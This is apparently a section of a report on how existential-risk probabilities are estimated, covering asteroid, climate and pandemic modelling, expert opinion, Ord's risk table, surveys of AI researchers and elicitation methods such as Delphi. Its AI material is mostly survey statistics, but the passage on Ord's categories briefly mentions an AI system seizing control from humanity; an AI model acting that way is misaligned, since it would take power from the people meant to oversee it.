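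The event can happen even if some premises are false. People might deploy dangerous systems by accident even if those systems do not look attractive, or build them out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith agreed that his chain left out such cases and said he would add a percentage point or two for them. In the discussion, he also said he did not think the main exceptions made up more than about half the risk. At that upper limit, the total would be about 10%, so adding one or two points may have been too little even by his own reasoning.

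Carlsmith's main reply was that refusing to break the event into steps is also risky, because people can easily overlook how many things have to go wrong. He had included an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and frames it in terms of both catastrophe and safety. Separate probabilities also let critics say which step they reject. Bensinger objected mostly to the conclusion, and Carlsmith asked him which premises he would change.

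Another participant, Gregory Lewis, said that good forecasters often divide questions this way, though the longest chain he could remember using had four steps. He thought dividing them helps in geopolitics because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. He added that an analyst can also make the opposite mistake by listing many routes to a catastrophe, finding each one fairly plausible, and concluding too quickly that at least one will occur.

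Long chains therefore do not always understate a risk, but an analyst can check for both errors. Before multiplying, she can estimate the final probability directly, then work out which stage accounts for any gap between that estimate and the product. She can also write a second chain for how the catastrophe would be avoided. If the two chains give a 5% chance of catastrophe and a 60% chance of avoiding it, she has either misjudged some of the stages or left out routes that account for the other 35%.

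## Adapting scientific models built for smaller events

An analyst who draws a fault tree has to decide which causes belong in it. For some hazards, scientists have already built and tested a detailed model of less extreme events, such as a few degrees of warming or an ordinary epidemic, and she can adapt that instead. Beard and colleagues describe three ways to do this. Some researchers apply or rerun the model to cover more extreme cases, some infer the chance of an extreme outcome from the uncertainty that the modellers report, and some correct the results for something they think the model leaves out.

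### Asteroids

The method works best for asteroids, because their orbits follow well-understood physics and astronomers can keep checking their predictions against new observations.

An analyst first needs to know how many asteroids there are, including those nobody has seen. Suppose a survey finds 80 bright asteroids and 20 dim ones, but it detects 80% of the bright ones and 20% of the dim ones. Then there are about 100 of each. *NEOMOD* (2023) makes this correction for near-Earth objects, the asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth. It simulates bodies arriving from 11 parts of the asteroid belt and one source of comets, then calibrates the model against what the Catalina Sky Survey detected between 2005 and 2012, allowing for what the survey would have missed.

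Telescopes measure brightness, so astronomers infer an asteroid's size by assuming how much sunlight it reflects. An asteroid at the usual brightness limit is about 140 metres across if it reflects 14% of the sunlight, but about 235 metres across if it reflects 5%. A count by brightness can therefore miss some large, dark asteroids. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) compared such a count with a later model that includes diameters, and found that the two gave similar impact rates.

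For their own estimate, they used *NEOMOD 2* (2023), an updated version of the model, to generate five million imaginary objects of about 140 metres or more. They calculated each orbit over 150 years, and three of the objects hit the Earth. The chance of an impact per object is therefore:

3 ÷ (5,000,000 × 150) = 4 in a billion per year

*The near-Earth asteroid population from two decades of observations* (2016) gives the same average. By mid-2023 astronomers had found 10,502 real asteroids of this size, which Nugent and colleagues took to be about 46% of the total. That implies a total of about 22,800, and a 0.9% chance per century that one hits the Earth.

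Nugent and colleagues' estimate rests on only three hits. They tested how it would change with one more or one fewer, which gives a range of 0.6% to 1.2% a century. This range is too narrow, since the 95% confidence interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, or 0.2% to 2.6% a century. They also list seven other estimates, the oldest from 1941, which range from one in 100,000 to one in 2,000 a year. Two of the most recent give one in 25,000 a year, a little under half of Nugent and colleagues' figure.

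Once astronomers have calculated an asteroid's orbit, they can usually tell whether it will hit the Earth in the coming decades. Nugent and colleagues note that no asteroid found so far has a meaningful chance of doing so, so an analyst can subtract the known ones from the total. The table applies the average of four in a billion to the counts in NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025). The calculation is rough because the average may differ between large and small asteroids.

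| Diameter | Found | Estimated still to find | Risk per century, counting all | Risk per century, counting only those still to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 kilometre | 874 | 50 | 0.04% | 0.002% |
| Over 140 metres | 11,373 | 14,000 | 1% | 0.6% |

Kelly Fast, NASA's planetary defence officer, gave similar figures for the smaller size in February 2026, saying that there are about 25,000 and that NASA has located about 40% of them (The Washington Times, 2026).

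Most of the fall in the first row is recent. In 1998, when Congress ordered NASA to search for asteroids over a kilometre across, astronomers knew of about 200, some 20% of the total, according to the magazine Astronomy (2025). The undiscovered share has since fallen from about 80% to about 5%. The long-run rate of impacts has not changed, but we now know that nearly all the large asteroids will miss the Earth in the near future.

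A newly discovered asteroid can look dangerous until astronomers have observed it for longer. In December 2025 astronomers put the chance that asteroid 2025 WA14 would hit the Earth at about one in a few thousand, but further observations cut that more than tenfold, according to the European Space Agency's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026). Rowe and Beard's collection includes a figure of this type, a one in 63,000 chance that asteroid 2013 TV135 would hit. That figure describes one asteroid at one stage of observation, so it would be a mistake to quote it as the risk from asteroids in general.

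### From impact to extinction

Astronomers agree fairly well about how often asteroids hit the Earth, but the consequences are much harder to estimate. The damage depends on the asteroid's size, speed and composition, the angle of impact, and where it lands. A large impact could fill the air with dust and sulphur dioxide, start fires on several continents and, at worst, stop photosynthesis.

Nugent and colleagues say there is little data for checking models of these global effects. Researchers rely on evidence from ancient impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear tests, none of which involved a modern food system. Many estimates also leave out how people would react. An evacuation could save many lives, and with years of warning a space agency might prevent the impact. When NASA's DART spacecraft hit an asteroid moon about 150 metres across, it shortened the moon's orbit by 33 minutes, but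 nobody has tried this on an asteroid large enough to threaten civilisation.

Published extinction estimates therefore still depend on judgement. Rowe and Beard cite Clark Chapman's 2004 figure of one in ten million a year for an extinction-level impact, or one in 100,000 a century. Pamlin and Armstrong's figure for the end of human life or a permanent collapse is about eight times lower, and both figures came from expert opinion.

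An analyst could start instead from the 0.002% chance that an undiscovered asteroid over a kilometre across hits this century. If she thinks between 0.1% and 10% of such impacts would end in extinction or permanent collapse, her estimate of the existential risk is between two in 100 million and two in a million. Better telescopes would barely narrow that range, because it comes from her uncertainty about the aftermath.

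### Climate change

Climate models can estimate warming, but not whether civilisation would survive it. Researchers who adapt them usually start from the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

In 2017 Yangyang Xu and Veerabhadran Ramanathan amended an IPCC model to include more of the uncertainty about future emissions. According to Rowe and Beard, Xu and Ramanathan found a 50% chance of more than 3 degrees of warming within eight decades and a 5% chance of more than 5 degrees. They called the range above 5 degrees "unknown" and wrote that it includes existential threats. The 5% is the chance of reaching those temperatures, not of an existential catastrophe.

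Ian Dunlop and David Spratt also started from IPCC modelling in 2017, but adjusted its results. They argued that the modelling left out slow feedbacks, such as carbon released by thawing permafrost, and put the chance of more than 4 degrees of warming at 50%. A missing feedback is a good reason to change an estimate, but the new estimate depends heavily on the size of the correction. For example, if a model's results follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.2 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.8, there is a 16% chance of more than 4 degrees. Adding half a degree to every result raises this to 35%, and adding 0.8 degrees raises it to 50%. An analyst who adjusts only the final figure can choose almost any answer, while one who puts the feedback into the model and runs it again has to show how it produces the extra warming.

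The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman used a third approach in their 2015 book *Climate Shock*. They used the IPCC's uncertainty about future warming to calculate the probability of extreme warming. Rowe and Beard report the results as at least a 3% chance of an eventual 6 degrees of warming with low to medium emissions, and about 10% with medium to high emissions.

Much of this uncertainty is about climate sensitivity, the long-run warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. If S is the sensitivity and C is the concentration in parts per million, compared with 280 before industrialisation, then:

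warming = S × log₂(C ÷ 280)

In 2013 the IPCC judged it "likely" that S was between 1.5 and 4.5 degrees. If an analyst fits a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long upper tail, so that 78% of the probability falls in that range, she gets a 2.7% chance of at least 6 degrees of warming at 550 parts per million and an 11% chance at 700. These results are close to Wagner and Weitzman's two figures. But "likely" can mean as little as 66%, which would raise the chances to 7% and 17%.

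In 2018 Rowe and Beard thought it worrying that a century of research had not ruled out a sensitivity above 6 degrees. The IPCC narrowed the range in 2021, after reviewing evidence from recent warming, ancient climates and physical processes. It judged a sensitivity between 2 and 5 degrees "very likely", meaning a probability of at least 90%. The table repeats the calculation with a probability of exactly 90% for the new range.

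| Outcome | 2013 range | 2021 range |
|---|---|---|
| 6 degrees at 550 parts per million | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 6 degrees at 700 parts per million | 11% | 10% |
| 10 degrees at 700 parts per million | 0.9% | 0.09% |

The middle row hardly changes because the new range excludes low values as well as high ones, which raises the middle of the curve from 2.6 to 3.2 degrees. The most extreme outcome becomes about a tenth as likely. This affects estimates such as John Halstead's from 2018, which put the chance of warming severe enough for an existential catastrophe at 3.5%, assuming a threshold of 10 degrees. Older figures for 6 degrees may still be reasonable if emissions are high, but anyone quoting an older figure for 10 degrees should recalculate it.

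The chance of 6 degrees of warming now depends more on which of the two concentrations is assumed than on which of the two sensitivity ranges is used, so an estimate also needs a forecast of emissions. In 2017, Adrian Raftery and his co-authors forecast emissions from trends in population, income and carbon intensity (emissions per unit of economic output). They found only a 5% chance of keeping warming below 2 degrees by 2100. Like any extrapolation, their forecast could miss extremes caused by a break in those trends.

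### Pandemics

As an example for pandemics, Beard and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Nita Madhav for AIR Worldwide, a firm that models catastrophes for insurers. Madhav used a model of pandemic influenza to assess the likelihood and impact of a modern equivalent of the 1918 Spanish flu.

In a very simple epidemic model, for example, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z, satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz), where R is the number of others each infected person would infect in a population with no immunity. With R at 2, about 80% of people catch it. If the disease kills 1% of those infected, about 64 million people die in a world of 8 billion.

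That answer assumes that nobody changes their behaviour. If people reduce contact enough that R falls to 1.1, only 18% catch the disease and about 14 million die. If they carry on as usual and hospitals fail, so that 3% of patients die, about 190 million die. The same virus kills more than 13 times as many people in the second case.

Even 190 million deaths would be about 2% of humanity. To kill five billion people with R at 2, the disease would have to kill 78% of those it infected, and no influenza pandemic on record has come close to that. The simple model also leaves out what would happen to farms and power stations if most of their workers died. Rowe and Beard think extinction from a pandemic is extremely unlikely, because people live in so many places and there are natural limits on how deadly and infectious a disease can be. Pamlin and Armstrong's figures imply that only one in 50,000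 pandemics severe enough to risk a collapse would lead to extinction or permanent collapse.

### Warnings or model failures

Scientists often run a model thousands of times with different inputs, and a few runs give extreme results. Beard and colleagues note a debate about whether to take these results seriously or dismiss them as failures of the model. Most models, including the IPCC's, were not designed for catastrophes, so either view could be right.

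Suppose 20 out of 1,000 climate runs end with more than 8 degrees of warming. An analyst who trusts the model reports a 2% chance. Her colleague points out that the model may be unreliable at such temperatures and discards all 20 runs, which in effect puts the chance at zero. But if the model is unreliable at those temperatures, it could also be underestimating the warming in the other 980 runs.

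They can partly settle this by checking each run against the past. Say 15 of the 20 extreme runs get the warming of the last century badly wrong, as do 100 of the other 980. Removing those runs leaves 885, of which 5, or about 0.6%, are extreme. In a real case, some of the models available for the IPCC's 2021 report had sensitivities above 5 degrees, and several of these simulated more recent warming than thermometers had recorded. The IPCC therefore did not use the raw spread of model results as its range for future warming.

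A model that matches the past well may still fail at 8 degrees, since some processes may only begin at high temperatures. The economist Robert Pindyck, whom Beard and colleagues cite in connection with this debate, made a broader criticism in 2013. He argued that the models economists use to value climate damage give no information about the chance of a catastrophe, whether their results are mild or extreme, because their descriptions of the damage have no real basis in theory or data. He still thought a catastrophe was possible and important.

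### What to check

Readers can start by finding out who adapted the model and what they changed. It is a good sign if the team includes people who work on the original model, or has published the altered version so that others can run it. But the last step of the estimate is whether civilisation would recover, and a climate scientist or epidemiologist may know no more about that than anyone else.

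How much to trust a model also depends on how close to the extreme anyone has tested it. The same laws of motion apply to an asteroid of any size, so successful predictions for small ones are good evidence about large ones. Influenza models can at best be tested against the 1918 pandemic, which killed a small percentage of the world's population. Ancient climates provide evidence about warming of 6 degrees or more, but no such warming has occurred since cities and farms have existed.

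Last, the reader should check whether the model includes people's responses, such as evacuation, quarantine, rationing or panic. If it stops at an impact, a temperature or a number of infections, the reader should find out who estimated the probability that this would lead to an existential catastrophe, and on what basis.

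## Asking one expert or surveying many

In many published estimates, that last step is based on somebody's opinion, given without direct reference to a specific model, dataset or analytical argument. Beard and colleagues counted 45% of sources as relying at least partly on opinion, including every source on artificial intelligence.

Some authors in this group simply state a number. John Halstead, writing about climate change, and Clark Chapman, writing about asteroids, reviewed a good deal of evidence first but used no particular method to turn it into a figure. The 45% also includes one 2008 survey five times. Counting it once would lower the share to about 42%.

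Scientists in many fields use expert opinion successfully when data are scarce, but people who estimate the risk of extinction cannot learn from how their estimates turn out. Beard and colleagues cite Granger Morgan, who cautions against using expert opinion for highly ambiguous phenomena because there may be no reliable expertise to draw on.

### One person's number

Three of the best-known figures for the total risk come from individuals.

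| Author | Figure | Outcome | Period | Reasoning given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom, 2002 | At least 25% | Existential catastrophe, in his broad sense | No end date | General arguments, adjusted for "the balance of evidence" |
| Martin Rees, *Our Final Century*, 2003 | At least 50% | Our present civilisation does not survive | To 2100 | Discussion of separate dangers, with no steps from them to the figure |
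| Toby Ord, *The Precipice*, 2020 | About 17% | Destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 100 years | A figure for each threat and chapters on the main ones, but no calculation |

These three estimates could all be right because they answer different questions. Rees, an astronomer, would count a collapse from which people later recovered, and Ord would not. Bostrom gave a minimum and no deadline, so a 17% risk this century, with more risk later, would also fit his figure.

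Rees, Bostrom and Ord also differ in how much a reader can check. Beard and colleagues class Rees's figure as an opinion without clear reasoning, offered as a scientist's warning. Bostrom seems to have started from a prior and updated it, which is sensible, but he gave no number for the prior or the size of the update. Ord gives readers the most to check, because they can at least see which threats make up his total.

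Recent statements about artificial intelligence are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three from AI researchers. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

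To compare Williams's figure with the others, a reader needs to know how likely he thinks that assumption is. If he thought regulation or a slowdown had an even chance of happening and would lower the risk to 10%, his overall estimate would be 40%.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop deep learning, recently told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed a reasonable estimate. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." His figure is evidence that a very well-informed person takes the danger seriously, but it gives us little basis for judging whether the chance is 2% or 30%.

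### Ord's table and its critics

Ord's table lists separate threats over the next 100 years. The last column below shows how much each contributes to their sum of about 19%.

| Threat | Ord's estimate | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 53% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 18% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 18% |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | 11% |
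| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |
| All other natural hazards | 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |

If the threats are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 17.8%, which fits Ord's total of about one in six.

Ord warned readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective or precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude and wrote that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In a 2024 lecture, he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen.

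There is a good case for publishing such a table. One reader could take "a serious risk" to mean one in ten, and another could take it to mean one in 10,000. With numbers, someone who thinks the risk from AI is one in 1,000 can see where she disagrees with Ord and by how much. People can also argue about what follows from the numbers. For example, Ord's figures imply that engineered pandemics are about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war, which matters to anyone deciding what to work on.

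The main danger is that other people will anchor on Ord's table. If later estimates are close to his, that may be because the people who made them had read his book.

Critics have also questioned the numbers themselves. A margin of a factor of three is very narrow for this subject. Rounding to the nearest power of ten can introduce an error of up to a factor of about 3.2 (the square root of ten), so Ord is in effect claiming to know the right power of ten. That is plausible for asteroids, but much less so for technologies that do not exist yet. Even an error within his margin can change the total a lot. If the AI figure alone is three times too high, the total falls to 12%, and if it is three times too low, the total rises to 36%.

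Some of the categories are vague. Ord writes mostly about an AI system that seizes control, but he also mentions a slow handover of power to AI and the deliberate misuse of powerful systems. It is unclear whether his one-in-ten estimate covers all of these. "Other risks from human activity" includes dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. This category and the unforeseen risks together make up more than a quarter of the sum, and no one can have much evidence about the unforeseen ones.

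The most serious complaint is that Ord does not show how he reached the figures. He wrote that they do not simply summarize the evidence in his chapters, because he knows more than he could fit into a few pages. That may well be true, but readers cannot check his reasoning, so they have to decide how far they trust him.

One critic responded by working out a figure for human extinction from an engineered pandemic in five steps, each conditional on the ones before:

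- A pathogen capable of causing extinction is possible: 1%.
- Making it becomes feasible within a century: 10%.
- Someone makes and releases it: 20%.
- Public health measures fail in every major country: 10%.
- Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late: 10%.

The product is two in a million, about 17,000 times lower than Ord's one in 30. The same critic put the risk from AI at 0.05%, 200 times lower than Ord's figure.

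The critic's numbers have problems too. The critic converted words into probabilities, making "very unlikely" 1%, "unlikely" 10% and "slightly less unlikely" 20%. Using 5%, 25% and 40% instead would have made the answer about 150 times higher. The last two steps are also likely to go wrong together, because a disease that spreads too fast for quarantine in every country leaves little time to develop a vaccine. The calculation covers only extinction, while Ord also counted collapses from which civilisation never recovers.

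I would not trust an estimate of two in a million any more than one in 30. But a virologist can say that 10% is much too low for one of the steps on the critic's list, and everyone can see how much that changes the estimate.

### Improving one person's judgement

Beard and colleagues describe several techniques from Tonn and Stiefel's 2013 paper that people working alone could use with few resources. They write that nobody had yet used these techniques well to estimate existential risk. Tonn and Stiefel call the ordinary approach, in which someone thinks hard and then names a number, a "holistic probability assessment".

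A researcher can improve her estimate by dividing the risk into threats that do not overlap. Suppose she first guesses that there is a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe this century. She then makes the table below, with invented numbers. She counts each catastrophe under the event that started it, so if a pandemic leads to a war and the war causes a collapse, she counts the collapse under the pandemic.

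| Starting event | Chance of the event | Chance that it leads to an existential catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Engineered pandemic | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Loss of control over AI | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Supervolcano or asteroid | 0.5% | 1% | 0.005% |
| Anything else | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

The products add up to about 2.9%, so she has to explain a gap of seven percentage points. If she can't say which row is too low, her first instinct was probably too high. More than two-thirds of the sum comes from one row, so she should spend the rest of her time there. If she later reads a better study of famine after nuclear war, she only has to change one cell.

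Another technique, evidential reasoning, weighs each piece of evidence separately from the estimator's prior. Beard and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks humanity's adaptability suggests a 30% probability that we will survive the next 1,000 years and a 10% probability that we will not. The other 60% is assigned to neither outcome, because this evidence does not bear on it.

Suppose she thinks that the spread of new weapons gives 10% support to survival and 20% to extinction, with 70% uncommitted. Dempster's rule, a standard way to combine such judgements, multiplies every pair of figures, discards the pairs that contradict each other and rescales the rest:

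- Survival: (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1) ÷ 0.93 = 32%
- Extinction: (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2) ÷ 0.93 = 23%
- Uncommitted: (0.6 × 0.7) ÷ 0.93 = 45%

She can conclude only that the chance of extinction is between 23% and 68%. A range is less quotable than a single figure, but it shows how little two pieces of evidence can establish. The rule assumes the pieces are independent. If she enters the same fact twice in different words, the uncommitted share shrinks even though she has learned nothing.

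An estimator can also start by imagining a scenario in which humanity goes extinct. She then estimates its share of all possible futures and its share of the futures that end in extinction. If her answers are 0.5% and 25%, extinction must make up 0.5% ÷ 25%, or 2%, of all futures. If another scenario gives 0.1% and 20%, the implied figure is 0.5%, which contradicts the first, so she needs to revise her answers. She continues until she has covered most of the ways humanity could go extinct.

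This technique can mislead because a vivid story can seem more likely than it is. People sometimes even judge a detailed story more probable than a simpler event that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on catastrophic risks discusses this bias and others, including overconfidence and scope neglect, the failure to respond to differences in scale.

Calibration training deals with overconfidence directly. In a typical exercise, a trainee answers 20 factual questions, such as the length of a river, by giving a range for each that she is 90% sure contains the answer. If she is well calibrated, about 18 of the ranges will contain the right answer. Many beginners score far lower, and they learn to widen their ranges. The training takes only a few hours, but Beard and colleagues found few estimators who mentioned having done it.

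The training helps less with very small probabilities. Suppose the trainee gives a probability of one in 1,000 to each of 1,000 events. If she is calibrated, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen. If the true chance of each is twice what she thinks, there is still a 14% chance that none will. It would take many thousands of questions to tell whether her "one in 1,000" should be "one in 500".

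### What a crowd can add

The usual reason for asking more people is that their errors may cancel out. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they answer independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, perhaps because of a common misconception, the majority will be right about 2% of the time.

The independence of respondents matters more than how many there are. If 30% of the variance in people's errors comes from something they share, such as having read the same popular book, averaging 1,000 answers reduces the typical error by only 45%. Averaging the answers of ten people who formed their views separately would reduce it by 68%.

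This is a problem for surveys of existential risk, because the people who know most about it tend to know one another. Beard and colleagues note that people often fill in these surveys at conferences, where others can influence their answers. Anonymous online surveys may help, but not if participants have already spent years discussing the question together.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 survey had this weakness. They asked people at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford for their best guesses about disasters before 2100. The median estimate for human extinction from any cause was 19%. The medians for particular threats included 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 4% for all wars and 2% for an engineered pandemic.

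Sandberg and Bostrom called the survey informal and told readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". Besides ordinary optimism and pessimism, they mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give an event a higher probability when someone has listed its parts. They also mentioned the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event more likely if examples come to mind easily, as they do at a conference about catastrophes. The participants had also chosen to attend, so probably few of them considered the risk negligible.

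### The surveys of AI researchers

Surveys are the main source of estimates of existential risk from artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series, inviting people who have published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. Katja Grace and her co-authors published the first of these surveys in 2018. Beard and colleagues consider surveys in the field generally poor but make an exception for this one.

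| Survey fielded | People analysed | Response rate | Median for an extinction-type outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% |

The 2016 figure comes from a different question than the others. Respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run results of AI that outperforms people at every task, and the 5% went to "extremely bad" results such as extinction. In the later surveys, AI Impacts asked directly how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to human extinction or an equally lasting and serious loss of human power. That outcome is close to an existential catastrophe as defined here, but quoting the answer as a probability of extinction alone overstates the risk of extinction. The question also has no time limit.

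The wording of the question affects the answers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median estimate was 5% when the question covered a catastrophe from any AI-related cause, but 10% when other respondents were asked about the same catastrophe happening because humans could not control advanced AI. These medians are inconsistent, since a catastrophe with one particular cause cannot be more likely than the same catastrophe from any AI-related cause. No individual was inconsistent, because different people answered the two versions.

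AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business news article, gives the details. The team emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues. They received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people invited by mistake. On the general question, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

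The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose much less. It was 16.2% in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Respondents tend to choose round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. Across all three versions of the question in the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred had answered 5% instead of 10%, the combined median would have been below 10%.

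The mean is higher than the median because some people gave very high answers. In 2024, 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. Someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because it gives every answer equal weight. The median is safer if some of the extreme answers may be careless. Neither figure shows how much respondents disagree, so a survey should publish the whole distribution.

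A low response rate leaves room for selection bias. If 51% of those who replied would give at least 10%, but only 30% of those who did not reply would, the share among everyone invited would be 32%, and the median would be lower than the published one. In 2023, the researchers found that most groups they could compare had responded at similar rates. This makes bias by characteristics such as region or seniority less of a concern, but it is weaker evidence on whether worried people were more willing to reply. AI Impacts also thinks the 2024 sample probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues the survey drew on.

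Who is surveyed can matter more than how many people answer. In February 2026, 59 existential risk leaders and researchers gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question and gave a mean of 50.5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to the audience having chosen to come, and partly to changes in the question, the answer format and AI itself since 2023.

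A set of interviews can have the same bias. Palisade Research, a non-profit, published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges finding the interviewees through its own contacts and over-representing members of safety teams. Estimates collected from those interviews would come from a very poor sample of AI researchers.

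Even a perfect sample would only show what AI researchers believe. They know a great deal about how AI systems work, but the risk also depends on how governments and companies would respond, which they do not study. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that they have no track record on this kind of prediction. Their answers about timing also give some reason to doubt their forecasts. In the 2024 survey, the median date for an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the median date for an even chance that machines could take over every occupation was 2098. Differences in definition may explain part of that 56-year gap, but probably not all of it.

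The answers also go out of date. The 2024 data were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them. In those data, 34% of respondents preferred slower AI development over the next five years. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The two surveys may have used different questions and samples, but it would be unwise to assume the 10% median still holds.

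*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10%. This may be only weak support for the human survey, because developers train their models on much of the same text, including news stories about earlier surveys. The 241 answers may contain hardly more information than one.

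### Why medians do not combine

Survey organisers often ask about the steps towards a catastrophe separately, such as the chance that someone builds a superintelligent AI and the chance that it causes human extinction if they do. Multiplying the median answers can give a misleading estimate of the overall risk.

| | AI is built | Extinction if it is built | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
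| Expert B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expert C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the two medians gives 0.25, nearly three times the median of the experts' own overall estimates. Two of the three experts put the risk at 0.09, but the result matches Expert B's estimate instead. Means have the same problem here. The mean for each step is 0.5, so multiplying them also gives 0.25, but the mean of the three overall estimates is 0.14.

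Adding the median estimates for separate threats also may not give the total risk. Suppose three experts consider three threats that cannot happen together, and each expert gives 30% to a different threat and 1% to each of the others. The median for every threat is 1%, so the medians add up to 3%, even though every expert puts the total risk at 32%. In this example, the means do add up to 32%.

In the 2008 Oxford survey, the medians for the separate threats add up to about 17%, close to the overall median of 19%. This match could easily be a coincidence, since the individual answers might have been as scattered as those in the example.

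To solve this, an organiser who wants the probability of extinction from AI should first multiply each expert's two answers, then take the median or mean of the products. She should also ask every expert for the overall probability directly, because an expert whose two answers imply 9% but who says 30% has probably misunderstood a question or left out a route to catastrophe. If she publishes the individual answers without names, other researchers can repeat the calculation and try a different average.

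## Structured elicitation, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets

In an ordinary survey, the organiser collects the answers and averages them. If one expert says 1% and another says 30%, neither has to explain the difference. Structured elicitation adds steps before, during or after the questions so that experts think harder, give their reasons and can change their answers. In 2020 Beard and colleagues found that researchers had hardly used it to estimate existential risk. Several groups have since tried it, mostly with forecasting tournaments and expert panels.

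### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. A facilitator runs it in rounds:

- The experts answer the same questions separately and give their reasons.
- The facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names.
- Experts whose answers are far from the rest have to justify them.
- Everyone answers again, and the facilitator can repeat the process.

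Suppose five experts estimate the chance that civilisation would never recover from a large nuclear war. Their first answers are 1%, 2%, 2%, 3% and 40%. The fifth expert explains that she expects the world's fertiliser trade to stop for a decade. The two who said 2% had not thought of this and move to 10%. The fifth expert learns about food stocks from the others and lowers her estimate to 20%. The median rises from 2% to 10% because of an argument that the others would not have seen in an ordinary survey.

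She might instead have dropped to 3% because she was tired of being the odd one out. The panel would then look more certain, although nobody had learned anything. Beard and colleagues warn about this, and about experts who refuse to change their estimates and so pull the group's answer towards their own. Discussion can even push people's views further apart, especially if they start to identify with opposing political or academic camps.

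The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), which existential risk researchers helped to develop, does not aim for consensus. Experts research the question and make a first estimate in private, then see one another's answers and discuss them directly. Each then gives a second estimate anonymously, and the organiser averages the second estimates. Direct discussion lets an expert ask a colleague what she means by "collapse", which is hard to do through a facilitator's summary. Because the experts don't have to agree, real differences of opinion are more likely to remain in the final estimates.

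When Beard and colleagues wrote their review, nobody had used Delphi to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe, though Bonnie Wintle and her co-authors had used it to identify emerging risks from biotechnology. Pamlin and Armstrong had held workshops for their report on global risks but not asked for more than one round of estimates.

### Giving some experts more weight

Roger Cooke's "classical" method leaves the experts' answers unchanged but gives some experts more weight than others. The organiser first asks calibration questions, whose answers she knows or can soon find out. The experts answer with ranges, as in calibration training. An expert gets a large weight if the truth falls inside her ranges about as often as it should and the ranges are narrow enough to be useful.

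Suppose one volcanologist puts the chance that a particular volcano will erupt within ten years at 2%, and another puts it at 12%. The plain average is 7%. If their answers to the calibration questions earn the first a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the weighted average is 4%. Weighting is sensible here because the organiser can ask about past eruptions at similar volcanoes, which calls for the same knowledge. Several studies have found that Cooke's method beats simple averaging.

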